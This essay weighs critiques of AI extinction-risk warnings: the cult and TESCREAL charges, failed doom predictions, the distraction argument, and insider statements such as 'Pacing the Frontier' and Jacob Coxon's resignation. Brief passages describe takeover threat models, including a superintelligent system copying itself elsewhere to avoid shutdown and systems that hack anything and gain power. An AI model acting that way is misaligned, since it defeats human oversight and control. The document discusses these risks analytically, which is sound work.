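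Andreessen does address the argument for risk, though he impugns people's motives before and after doing so and suggests that some of them are paid to worry. He writes that impugning motives "isn't sufficient" and that the arguments deserve an answer on their merits. He objects that AI is not alive, so it can't want to kill anyone. But a chess program isn't alive, and it will still take an undefended queen. The extinction-risk claim requires only that a system behave as if it had goals. He also objects that nobody has said what would falsify the fear, which is a fair challenge and bears on whether the believers respond to evidence.

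### Two worldviews

In 2025 the journalist Sigal Samuel made a gentler case in Vox, under a headline saying that those who warn of doom are selling a worldview rather than making an argument. Samuel had read Yudkowsky and Soares's book alongside work by people who think AI is a normal technology. The fullest statement of that view is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. Samuel found each side convincing in turn but could not hold both views at once, just as a viewer of the rabbit-duck drawing sees only one animal at a time.

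Samuel took this as a clue that each side has its own worldview, with its own assumptions, ways of interpreting evidence, ways of predicting, and values. Samuel argued that because these parts support one another, the whole can look more plausible than it is, and a reader who sees only the whole may miss a faulty part. Samuel concluded that readers should examine each part of the story before believing it.

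That is good advice, and it applies equally to the people who expect AI to be normal. Samuel documents only one reader's difficulty in holding two views together, which could be due to the views or to the reader. Nothing in the argument implies that Yudkowsky and Soares would have reached their conclusion whatever the facts were, so it isn't a debunking argument. Samuel also explains their reasoning with some care, starting with the fact that companies train language models without understanding what goes on inside them. The headline is misleading, because a worldview can contain arguments, and Samuel describes several.

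### Rituals and scandals

Ian Duncan, a software engineer, wrote the longest version of the charge. He published *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) on 16 September, eight days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Duncan's father-in-law, a hospital doctor, had told him about a co-worker who had a panic attack over AI and was unsure whether to have children. Duncan wanted to explain to people outside Silicon Valley who was giving these warnings.

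Much of the essay retells events that others had already documented. In December 2025 nearly five hundred people gathered in a Berkeley music hall for Secular Solstice, the rationalists' midwinter ceremony. There was a choir of 28, and the chandeliers dimmed one by one. At the darkest point the organiser, Raymond Arnold, told the room, "I don't think we're gonna make it." Duncan also describes workshops that former participants call coercive, a splinter sect with links to six deaths, and a network of friendships, love affairs and grants across AI safety organisations.

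Many readers told him that this amounted to one long ad hominem. He replied a month later in *Who Owns the Machines?* (Duncan, 2026) by separating two claims that he thinks the movement makes. One is that its members deserve the public's trust to keep AI safe. Anyone who asks for a position of trust should expect people to look into their past, and he calls this a "reference check". The other claim is that AI is very likely to kill everyone, which he disputes on its merits. The argument about trust goes like this:

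1. Many of the people who judge whether AI is safe come from one social scene.
2. That scene has repeatedly failed to deal with misconduct among its own members.
3. Its members therefore should not be the ones who check AI companies, or one another, on the public's behalf.

Some solid evidence supports the second premise. The community's main training organisation admitted that it had lent legitimacy to a man who faced what it called credible allegations of abusing two former partners. Duncan infers that people who handle such a case badly will also be bad at designing safeguards for AI. This inference is less certain, because the two tasks have little in common beyond a willingness to confront friends.

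He supports the first premise partly with a rough calculation. An engineer who changes jobs every few years might have 600 colleagues in a decade. If each of them has 600 more, that makes 360,000 people, about the size of the Bay Area's whole engineering workforce. Duncan admits that the calculation ignores overlap between these circles. It also puts sceptics of AI risk within two connections of everybody else, so it can't single out the people who worry. His concern about evaluators who are close friends or lovers of the people they evaluate does not depend on the calculation. According to the Chinese site Huxiu, which published a translation of the September essay with a summary, he wants people to declare conflicts of interest and outsiders to repeat the tests and supervise the process, which would be sensible whether the danger is large or small.

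Duncan compares extinction from AI to a planet-killing asteroid strike, which he thinks deserves somebody's attention but is too improbable to build policy around. He calls estimates such as one in ten "vibes with a percent sign" because they have no base rate behind them. He is right that nobody has measured the probability, but that is equally a problem for his own judgement that it is very low. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting craters and tracking orbits, but nobody has comparable evidence for AI.

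### Would they believe it anyway?

The rituals would not matter to the extinction-risk claim if participants still responded to evidence. To debunk their belief, a critic has to show that the group would have come to hold it even if AI were harmless. This could happen if the group punished members who doubt, cut them off from other opinions, or found an excuse whenever a prediction failed.

Duncan's account of Solstice gives a little evidence that Arnold's fear of AI seems to have shaped the ritual more than it came from it. Arnold first held Solstice in 2011, for nineteen friends, and imagined it as a broad humanist holiday. By 2025 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50%, and he came back to reshape the ceremony because he thought it could no longer deal with extinction in a healthy way. Still, a yearly gathering like this may well help to keep a fear alive. The ceremony also counts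 against the suspicion that the warnings are marketing, because Arnold was not selling anything when his voice broke as he told his friends that they would not survive.

The evidence that dissent is punished is mostly about social pressure. According to Huxiu's summary, Duncan thinks sexual relationships, power and positions on AI policy are so entangled in this scene that a person who refuses to go along may lose all their friends. He also argues that members came to treat belonging to a community devoted to overcoming irrationality as proof that they had overcome it. If that is right, someone who breaks with the group also loses a credential for being rational.

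But rationalists also argue about AI in public, and some of the best-known critics are close to them. Robin Hanson, who disputed the premise about training in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, shared a blog with Yudkowsky when Yudkowsky was writing the Sequences. After Barnett and colleagues published their attack on the same book, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who worry about AI discuss it, reposted it there, explaining "I did it because I liked it myself." One reader answered Barnett and colleagues by linking to something Yudkowsky had written on the subject years before, which does look like citing scripture, but nobody had to take the attack down.

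Outside critics get replies as well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (Gray, 2017) within three months of the Zagreb talk. Gray linked to the talk and discussed the inside arguments in detail before the outside ones. In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate and accused him of personal attacks. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined the debate, denied the accusation and gave his reasons for thinking AI might be less dangerous. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter to Steven Pinker On AI*, called Pinker's writing on the subject "dishonorable" and joked that he had proposed a debate only because duels are illegal, but agreed to respond. Pinker returned to the subject at length in November, in *Will We All Go Together When We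 Go?* (Pinker, 2026).

Pinker is outside the Berkeley group and risks no friendships there by disagreeing with it, so his case is weak evidence of how the group treats its own doubters. A survey of people who left the group, or of members who privately think the risk is small, would be better evidence than any of these exchanges.

*Isolation.* Duncan complains that the community's alumni work in AI companies, safety institutes and foundations, which is the opposite of living in a remote compound. People who train and test AI models see much evidence about how the models behave, and they have colleagues who don't share their views. But a community can have wide influence and still hear little criticism if its members hire and fund one another.

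In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes asking, at a talk by Paris Marx, a left-wing critic of the technology industry, why people who fear extinction and people who protest against data centres have so little to do with each other. The audience laughed. Wennerberg thinks that few people outside the "rationalist-adjacent" community take the warnings very seriously, and partly blames how the warnings are written. But the laughter may also be a sign that the audience hears little from people who fear extinction.

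*No revision after failed predictions.* Yudkowsky has reversed his position on the most important question of his career, whether to build superhuman AI. In 2000, aged about twenty, he co-founded an institute to build it, and he later came to think that building it would kill everyone. Watkins, a hostile reviewer, also remarks on how dramatically he has changed his mind. Duncan thinks Yudkowsky's technical opinions changed a lot, but that his sense of being the one person who saw what was coming stayed the same. Both accounts can be true, and the change in his technical opinions is the part that bears on whether he responds to evidence.

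The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes dated predictions, revised its forecasts in November 2026. Wennerberg reports that the group expects an AI system that can match an employee of an AI lab to arrive in 2027. Revising a date is not enough to show that someone is following the evidence, because a prophet whose date has passed will also announce a new one. It is more reassuring if forecasters publish their dates in advance, sometimes move them earlier as well as later, and become less worried when a predicted step fails to happen. The forecast is for 2027, so readers will soon be able to see what this group does.

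Forecasts that give a probability are harder to prove wrong. In response to the revised dates, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance at "maybe 20%" that within a year people would be dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally because of misaligned AI. A normal year would be only weak evidence against him, since he gave it a probability of 80%. Compared with a sceptic who was almost certain of a normal year, his view would have a likelihood ratio of 0.8. If he made the same forecast ten years running and each year was normal, the ratio would fall to about 0.11, and readers would have good reason to stop listening. Andreessen asked what would falsify the hypothesis. A long run of normal years would count heavily against forecasts like this one, but much less against a forecaster who says only that danger will begin once AI systems pass some level of ability.

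The group has also made one large prediction successfully. Duncan recalls that when he moved to the Bay Area in early 2020, the best language model he could try was GPT-2, which lost coherence after a few sentences, and people who expected such programs to become immensely powerful sounded like crackpots. He says that the technology then improved and made them "look prescient". As he points out, someone can be right that a technology will become powerful and wrong about what it will do, like those who predicted in 1995 that the internet would improve democracy. Still, a group that ignored evidence could have foreseen the growth in AI's power only by luck.

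There is good evidence that rationalists influence one another, so a reader should not count fifty of them as fifty independent opinions. To debunk their concern, a critic would also have to show that they would fear AI whatever it was like, and there is little evidence of that.

### People who reached the same view outside the group

Hinton was at Google when he became worried, and Bengio was at a university in Montreal. Andreessen concedes that some of the "true believers" are "actual innovators of the technology", but says the cult has pulled in industry experts. Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, goes further and calls everyone who works on AI safety outside the core group "in effect, a smokescreen" for that group.

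Moves like these protect the charge from counterexamples, but they also prevent it from explaining why anyone fears extinction. If a critic counts anyone who fears extinction as a member or a tool of the cult, then saying that Hinton belongs to it means only that he fears extinction.

When Andreessen remarks that the present panic about AI is not the first, he links to a counterexample, an article about Norbert Wiener titled "The Original AI Doomer". Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people might give a machine a purpose they did not really want and then be unable to stop it. He died in 1964, fifteen years before Yudkowsky was born.

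A more modest form of the charge is that people like Hinton and Bengio got their arguments from the rationalists. This is partly true, since instrumental convergence was a familiar idea on LessWrong long before either man warned the public about extinction. But rejecting an argument because of where it first circulated would be the genetic fallacy. Hinton and Bengio are like an engineer who checks a colleague's report on a dam before signing it, so their agreement still adds some evidence.

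Too many researchers answered the AI Impacts survey for them all to belong to a close community like Arnold's, and their median estimate for extinction or a similar disaster was 5%. Arnold puts the probability above 50%, and Yudkowsky puts it at about 99%. Life in a close community therefore doesn't explain well why people take the risk seriously, since so many outsiders do too. It more plausibly explains why some members are so much more certain than researchers in general.

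### Predictions of doom that failed

Critics often add that people have always predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (Robbins, 2026) gives the example of Wulfstan, Archbishop of York, who told the English in 1014, when a Viking army was in the country, that the world was "nearing the end". The world did not end, but the Danes conquered England two years later.

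*Memetic Judo #1*, a LessWrong post written to help activists answer objections, describes the argument that no prediction of human extinction has ever come true, so new ones are probably wrong as well. The writer thinks the argument has some force but is weak. It does not belong with the cult charge, because it has nothing to do with the speaker and would count just as much against a warning from someone with no ties to rationalists.

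The best-known reply is that survivors can only observe failed predictions of extinction. Suppose prophets on each of a thousand inhabited planets predict extinction ten times, and each prediction has an even chance of coming true. About one planet will survive all ten. Its inhabitants will look back on ten failed predictions, just as they would if the prophets had been talking nonsense.

This reply weakens the argument from past failures but does not refute it. The philosopher John Leslie described a prisoner who faces fifty expert marksmen, hears them fire and finds that every one has missed. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. In the same way, people who have survived many predicted extinctions have some reason to think that the predicted threats were never very dangerous, although philosophers disagree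 about how much. Survivors can also count the disasters that stopped short of extinction. If the world were as fragile as the prophets said, there should have been several that killed half of humanity.

The argument also depends heavily on which predictions go on the list. Will Petillo, who contributed a section to *Memetic Judo #1*, notes that most prophecies of doom had a religious basis. From memory, he lists four warnings that many scientists supported, about overpopulation, the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war. He thinks the last three were correct and that people are still here because they acted on them. This reasoning is risky because a failed prophet can always say that the warning worked. The ozone warning has independent evidence behind it, since scientists measured the damage and traced it to particular chemicals. It shows that experts can be right about a serious danger,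 but not how good they are at predicting extinction, because a thinner ozone layer would not have killed everyone.

Sceptics select their examples too. Andreessen refers readers to the Pessimists Archive, a collection of past panics about new technology. Jacobs asked in the margin whether anyone had ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a technology and, if so, where they were in the archive.

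A reader might ignore all these difficulties and take the record at face value. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. If something has happened s times in n trials, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will happen next time is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

After a hundred failed predictions of the end of the world, the rule gives the next one a probability of 1 in 102, or about 1%. A reader who accepts that figure has good reason to reject Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but may still accept the extinction-risk claim, because a 1% chance that everyone dies is not obviously negligible. After ten thousand failed predictions, the figure falls to about 0.01%, which would be much easier to dismiss. But to count that many, the reader would have to treat centuries of sermons like Wulfstan's as the same kind of prediction as a computer scientist's forecast.

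## The TESCREAL argument that AI risk is an ideology

Writers who call the rationalists a cult mostly describe how they live, while Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres are more interested in where rationalist ideas came from. Gebru is a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms and founded a research institute, DAIR. Torres is a philosopher who spent years in the movement that both now criticise. In April 2024 they published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in the online journal First Monday. They argued that leading companies' goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any mental task a person can, comes from seven related ideologies. They traced these ideologies back to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human species by controlling who has children.

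### Seven movements under one name

Torres invented the acronym to avoid repeatedly listing all seven names. In the 2023 Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle and treats the next three movements in the acronym as variations on it.

| Letters | Movement | Main idea | A leading figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | People should use technology to become a superior kind of being | Julian Huxley |
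| E | Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, with help from free markets | Max More |
| S | Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon change the world faster than people can follow | Ray Kurzweil |
| C | Cosmism | Humanity's descendants, some of them digital, should spread through the universe and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel |
| R | Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
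| EA | Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill |
| L | Longtermism | Improving the far future is a leading moral priority | Nick Bostrom |

The history starts with Francis Galton, who founded eugenics in Victorian England. His followers wanted people with traits they admired to have more children, and people they considered unfit to have none. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, that Gebru and Torres distinguish this from a second wave of eugenics, whose supporters hoped genetic engineering would improve people within a single generation without controlling who had children.

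Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, connects the two waves. He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and he wrote that the human species "can, if it wishes, transcend itself". Globaia's guide to the paper lists later signs of the same preoccupation with ranking people. In 1996 leading members of the Extropian mailing list compared the intelligence of different races. One of them, Bostrom, later an Oxford philosopher, has apologised for his message, though Torres says he did not withdraw the claim about intelligence. In 2002 Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, among the threats to humanity's future. More recently, the Centre for Effective Altruism tested a system for scoring people that deducted points for an IQ below 120 and rated people who worked on AI above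 those who worked on poverty or climate change.

Gebru and Torres also document how much the movements overlap. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, took part in the Extropian movement and helped found longtermism. His Oxford institute shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism, as Torres recalled in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* Yudkowsky was an Extropian in the 1990s, before he started LessWrong. Goertzel, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" and co-wrote the first book on it, hoped to create a "transhuman AGI" that would succeed humanity.

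Money connects the movements to the companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested early in DeepMind and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. Elon Musk and Peter Thiel helped start OpenAI. Gebru said that Anthropic had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists.

This is good evidence that a fairly small network of people encouraged one another to build AGI and paid for some of the work. Their influence probably explains the early years best. Gebru remembers that more than ten years ago most AI researchers laughed at such people, so anyone who funded AGI then needed a reason other than the prevailing opinion in the field. Their influence explains less about the present, when companies expect AI to make them a lot of money. Torres accepts that the profit motive drives Microsoft and Google but considers the ideology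 just as important.

### Why the authors oppose building AGI

Gebru and Torres think nobody can build AGI safely, because engineers can't test a system that is supposed to do everything. If a company makes a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, its engineers can test it on thousands of scans from patients whom doctors have already diagnosed, and can tell hospitals not to use it for anything else. But if the company sells a system for any purpose, nobody can list all the tests it would need. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

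That is an engineering argument, and it does not depend on Huxley's connection to eugenics. Many people who fear extinction would accept it, since they also say that nobody knows how to test a system far more capable than its makers. Yudkowsky is one of Gebru and Torres's main targets, but all three want to stop companies from building such a system.

They also object to the race for AGI because large models use a great deal of energy, and the harm falls mostly on people who are already badly off. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* adds that people in the movement use "the language of 'safety'" to avoid answering for harm they have already done. A company that says it is protecting humanity from a future AI system can attract less criticism for the system it sells today.

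The charge covers enthusiasts as well as people who warn of extinction. Andreessen once described himself as a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. Torres thinks Andreessen and Yudkowsky hope for much the same future, in which people defeat death and settle the galaxy, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. DAIR quotes Torres's remark that the visions of effective altruists and accelerationists, who want to develop AI as fast as possible, are "more or less identical".

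### Three conclusions that people run together

A reader might draw any of these conclusions from the history:

- The ideology explains why these people believe that AI could cause extinction.
- Their priorities are morally wrong.
- The extinction-risk claim is false.

Gebru and Torres mainly explain why people are trying to build AGI. They write that "TESCREAList ideologies drive the AGI race", while allowing that many people who work on it don't hold these views. The ideology doesn't easily explain the fear of AI, because if it leads Yudkowsky to expect extinction and Andreessen to expect abundance, something else must account for the difference. It could more plausibly explain their shared belief that AI far more capable than people is possible and will arrive soon. To debunk that belief, a critic would have to show that evidence about AI played no part in it, and the history of eugenics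 can't show that.

The authors plainly assert that the movement's priorities are wrong, and Torres's best evidence is what its leading thinkers have written. Bostrom considered a future that might contain 10⁵² digital lives, and gave this estimate a 1% chance of being right. He then asked what it would be worth to reduce the risk of losing that future by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰. The expected gain is:

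10⁵² lives × 1% × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

About 8 billion people are alive today, so on this arithmetic a tiny reduction in the risk outweighs almost anything that could happen to them. Torres asks what someone who accepts this would refuse to do, a concern readers can share without knowing anything about Huxley. When someone asked Yudkowsky how many people could die to prevent AGI, he answered that enough should survive to repopulate the Earth, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday".

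The historical link to eugenics adds little to the moral case. Galton also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to detect racial bias in algorithms, and nobody thinks this makes their work eugenic. A critic needs recent evidence to show that a movement has kept its founders' contempt for some kinds of people. The scoring system with the IQ threshold is such evidence, though it shows what some leaders of one organisation tried rather than what all seven movements believe.

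The paper does not argue that the extinction-risk claim is false, and the history it recounts could not show that, since people with ugly ideas can be right about a danger. Torres does not think that fear of technological catastrophe is unique to the movement. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, quotes Torres as writing, while a critic of longtermism, that if technology continues to advance at the present rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if".

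### Replies to the bundle

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh published an early reply in 2023. They objected that Gebru and Torres had combined groups with opposed views and reasoned like conspiracy theorists.

The complaint that the term lumps together opposed groups is sound as far as policy goes. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and Andreessen's firm, for instance, took opposite sides on SB 1047, so classing both as TESCREALists would not have helped a legislator decide how to vote.

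The comparison with conspiracy theories is less fair. Gebru and Torres don't allege a secret plan, and anyone can check the donations and the shared offices. But conspiracy theorists also tend to treat acquaintance as agreement, and that mistake is easy to make with Torres's definition of a TESCREAList as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". The definition would include a nurse who reads LessWrong and gives to a malaria charity on effective altruists' advice, whatever she thinks about AI.

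Hughes and Sennesh also want to defend futurism from a left-wing position. In Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025), they discussed the acronym's faults and alternatives to "bourgeois futurism". Someone who hopes to win socialists over to transhumanism will dislike seeing it grouped with Thiel. That gives them a motive for writing the reply, but readers can judge for themselves the complaint that the acronym ‌groups opponents together.

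Torres answers such objections by saying that the movements grew out of one another, like towns that have spread until nobody can see the borders between them. Torres says that not everyone in them holds the most radical views, but the most influential people often do. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference article, Torres adds that this framework addresses the "root causes" of the race for AGI, while other critics deal with its consequences. This is a reasonable defence of studying the movements together, but it doesn't justify inferring what a particular effective altruist believes from what an Extropian wrote in 1996.

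Brennan made that distinction in the magazine Asterisk. Republicans and Democrats disagree about most things, but a medieval peasant would notice that both believe in elections and free speech. In the same way, an outsider in Silicon Valley might notice that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan thinks the label is useful for pointing out such assumptions, but also thinks Torres too often writes as if everyone who accepts one of the ideas accepts them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets.

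Brennan also argued that the dispute about priorities is mostly about facts. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within thirty years will worry about it whether or not they care about digital people in the distant future. A 1% chance that everyone dies is an expected 80 million deaths among people alive now. That reasoning doesn't depend on Bostrom's 10⁵² lives, so a critic who rejects it has to dispute the 1%.

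Some replies use the critics' method against them. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' language about millenarian movements to Christian theology of the early and middle twentieth century. Brennan attributes Torres's criticism to "a complete rejection of technological progress", citing an article in which Torres proposed to slow or halt further innovation. Brennan points out that premature babies depend on technology to survive, so Torres's ideal society might be dangerous too. This objection is relevant to whether to follow Torres's advice about technology, but it doesn't affect what Bostrom wrote in 2002. A theological origin for the critics' vocabulary would also be no better as a refutation than Huxley's presidency is.

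### When people ask for power

Gebru and Torres have a better case for using history when the question is whom to trust. AI companies say they are building AGI for the benefit of humanity. Somebody will have to decide what counts as a benefit, and outsiders have little evidence of the builders' intentions besides their word. Facts about what the builders have valued in the past are therefore relevant, as such facts were for Duncan's "reference check".

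Suppose a foundation offers to run a city's special schools, and parents discover that its directors once scored job applicants by IQ. The parents would have good reason to ask how the foundation would treat their children, even if everything it said about teaching methods was true. The Centre for Effective Altruism's scoring system raises a similar question about people who want to shape AI policy. Huxley's presidency is a much weaker reason to ask, because it ended more than sixty years ago.

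This defence applies to enthusiasts who want to build AGI and to safety organisations that want to test it or advise governments about it, and it supports outside supervision of both. It gives no reason to think the danger is small. If anything, someone who believes the wrong people are building AGI has an extra reason to be afraid.

The critics also ask readers to trust them. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that the movement's control of funding was "preventing me from doing my job", so she has a professional interest in weakening it. Torres used to belong to the movement and so has useful expertise, but former members may also hold grudges. These are reasons to check their account against the documents, which readers can mostly do.

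### Assessing the arguments without the people

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, took the opposite approach. They collected three common arguments from newspapers, blogs and interviews, rewrote each as a list of premises, and assessed it without regard to who had made it. They even declined to say whether any given critic accepted a whole argument, since they considered it "of little or no relevance" to focus on individuals. Gebru appears among their examples, for saying that people who invest in AI use talk of extinction to divert attention from present harms. They called this the distraction argument:

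1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate about regulation, lets companies direct the discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm that AI does today.
3. Therefore, it distracts people from the harm that AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each alleged effect happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the growing fear. They also found that politicians were attending to present harms. Newsom signed laws on deepfakes the same month he vetoed SB 1047, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered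 bias, fraud and lost jobs. Interest in AI ethics, judging by web searches, had grown or held steady, and organisations working on it were still receiving funding.

Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the claim of distraction is "largely unsupported", though they allowed for some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction, and an engineer who spends a month on it can't spend that month on anything else.

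The evidence counts against a confident claim of distraction, but it is too thin to show that there was none. Interest in AI ethics might have grown faster in 2023 if nobody had mentioned extinction, and there is no way to test this. The distraction argument also concerns only priorities, since a warning can draw attention away from other problems whether or not it is correct.

The other two arguments address the danger more directly. One is that AI threatens humanity only through human carelessness or malice, so people can deal with the threat by correcting those faults and needn't study AI takeovers separately. Swoboda and colleagues replied that people may have to study takeovers to learn which faults matter most. The other argument is that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous system, for instance by refusing to build it or by turning it off. Swoboda and colleagues thought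 that a superintelligent system would anticipate an attempt to turn it off and copy itself elsewhere. That conclusion follows rather easily, because such a system outdoes people by definition. Their doubts about stopping development earlier are more persuasive because they rest on experience. When the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause in 2023, none did.

Risto Uuk, one of the authors, works at that institute, so a reader could reasonably wonder whether the team chose its evidence to fit the conclusion. But the paper states its premises, and a critic who thinks that politicians neglected present harms can look for laws that failed. The method's real limitation is that it leaves out trust. Because the analysis names no one, it can't help a reader decide whether effective altruists should help to run a government's AI institute.

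### The label in October 2026

In 2024 Gebru and Torres mainly wanted to explain why companies build AGI, but by 2026 other writers were using their acronym to explain why people warn against it. One example is *The End of the World As We (Don't) Know It* (Wallens, 2026), which the Reactionary Politics Research Network published on 16 October. According to its subtitle, claims that AI could cause an apocalypse "conceal" the "true reactionary aims" of technology industrialists.

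Wallens writes about company heads and former employees together, and calls TESCREAL one of the most common belief systems behind the whistleblowers' claims. Wallens concedes that individual motives may vary, but attributes the ideology to the industry as a whole. Gebru and Torres had been more careful, and said that many people who work on AGI don't subscribe to it. To discount a particular whistleblower's warning, a critic would need evidence that this person holds the beliefs and would have given the warning regardless of what they saw at work.

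The label has also become less precise. Wallens describes Extropianism as the view that human cloning is the best way to improve people. Max More defined extropy by a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity for improvement, without mentioning cloning.

Wallens asks some good questions. One is why the companies don't shut down their systems if extinction is close. A chief executive should have to answer that, but a former employee has no system to shut down. Wallens also asks how machines would kill everyone, and says the experts who warn of it can't answer such basic questions. Swoboda and colleagues had summarised two answers the year before. People might use AI to make weapons, and researchers had already shown that a program for designing medicines could generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Or people might lose control of an AI system, as Hinton and Bengio fear.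 Wallens may think neither could kill everyone, but would have to explain why.

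## Insiders as witnesses and the resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI systems do much of the research that produces the next AI systems. One such tool might be a reliable way for one country to check that another is keeping to an agreed limit. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stressed that the employees wanted governments to have the option to slow down later, and were not asking anyone to slow down yet.

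The signatories say the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They say nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress, but they see "a real risk" that AI systems would improve faster than people learn to understand or control them. People might then need time to strengthen security and oversight, they say, but no company or country wants to slow down while its rivals carry on, and nobody yet has the means to slow them all down together.

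The statement that more than a thousand employees signed does not mention extinction. Some of them plainly have it in mind, like Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote in a personal comment that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Laura Weidinger of Google wrote instead about governance and the public interest, and Christian Ryan of Anthropic wrote about liberty and prosperity. The signatures therefore do not show that all the employees endorse the extinction-risk claim.

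### What a job shows that a prize does not

A prize shows that someone has done excellent work, whereas a job at an AI company lets a person see what happens inside it. Suppose a dam has a night watchman. He may know much less about concrete than a prize-winning engineer in another city, but he knows that the pumps now run all night and that the managers have stopped joking about the cracks. He is an authority on these things because he is there, but he has no special authority on how long the wall will hold.

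The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. When they write that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, they are reporting their own opinions, and nobody is better placed to do so. Others describe what they have seen at work. Matthew Rahtz of Google has spent three years measuring what AI models can do and still found the recent pace of progress "a shock". Stephanie Chan, also of Google, has worked in AI for a decade and reports being surprised by the speed of progress every few months, despite constantly updating predictions.

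These observations are useful, but they also count a little against insiders as forecasters. If people with an excellent view of the technology keep misjudging where it will be in a few months, their forecasts for the next ten years deserve some caution. In the past they expected too little, but their next error could go either way.

The number of signatures is also weaker evidence than it seems. According to Stan, Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, so an employee of either company took no great risk by signing. As with the 2023 statement, some may have followed their managers, and readers don't know how many colleagues declined. Because the signatories work for fierce competitors, the statement is unlikely to serve one company at the expense of the others. It might still serve all of them if it led to rules that only large companies could afford to follow.

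The executives' remark about competitive pressure needs the most care. They know better than anyone what pressure they feel, but that pressure is also the most flattering explanation of why they continue work they consider dangerous. A factory owner who says competition forces him to pollute the river may be telling the truth, but he would say the same thing if it were false.

### The resignation and the replies

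Six weeks later, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and for the last few months at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which developers feed a model enormous amounts of data to raise its raw ability. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon was leaving the industry.

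Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but had joined the race because they believed no rival would act as responsibly as they would. He said that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) also quotes his prediction of "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. According to the Israeli site CTech, he argued that governments might eventually need extraordinary measures to prevent a global race, including a temporary ban on improving what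 models can do.

Stanciuc pointed out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure the researchers were under, but did not call it fake, a distinction that got lost in much of the argument that followed. Coxon also thought that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop such systems.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day. (Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of that happening within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers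 believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

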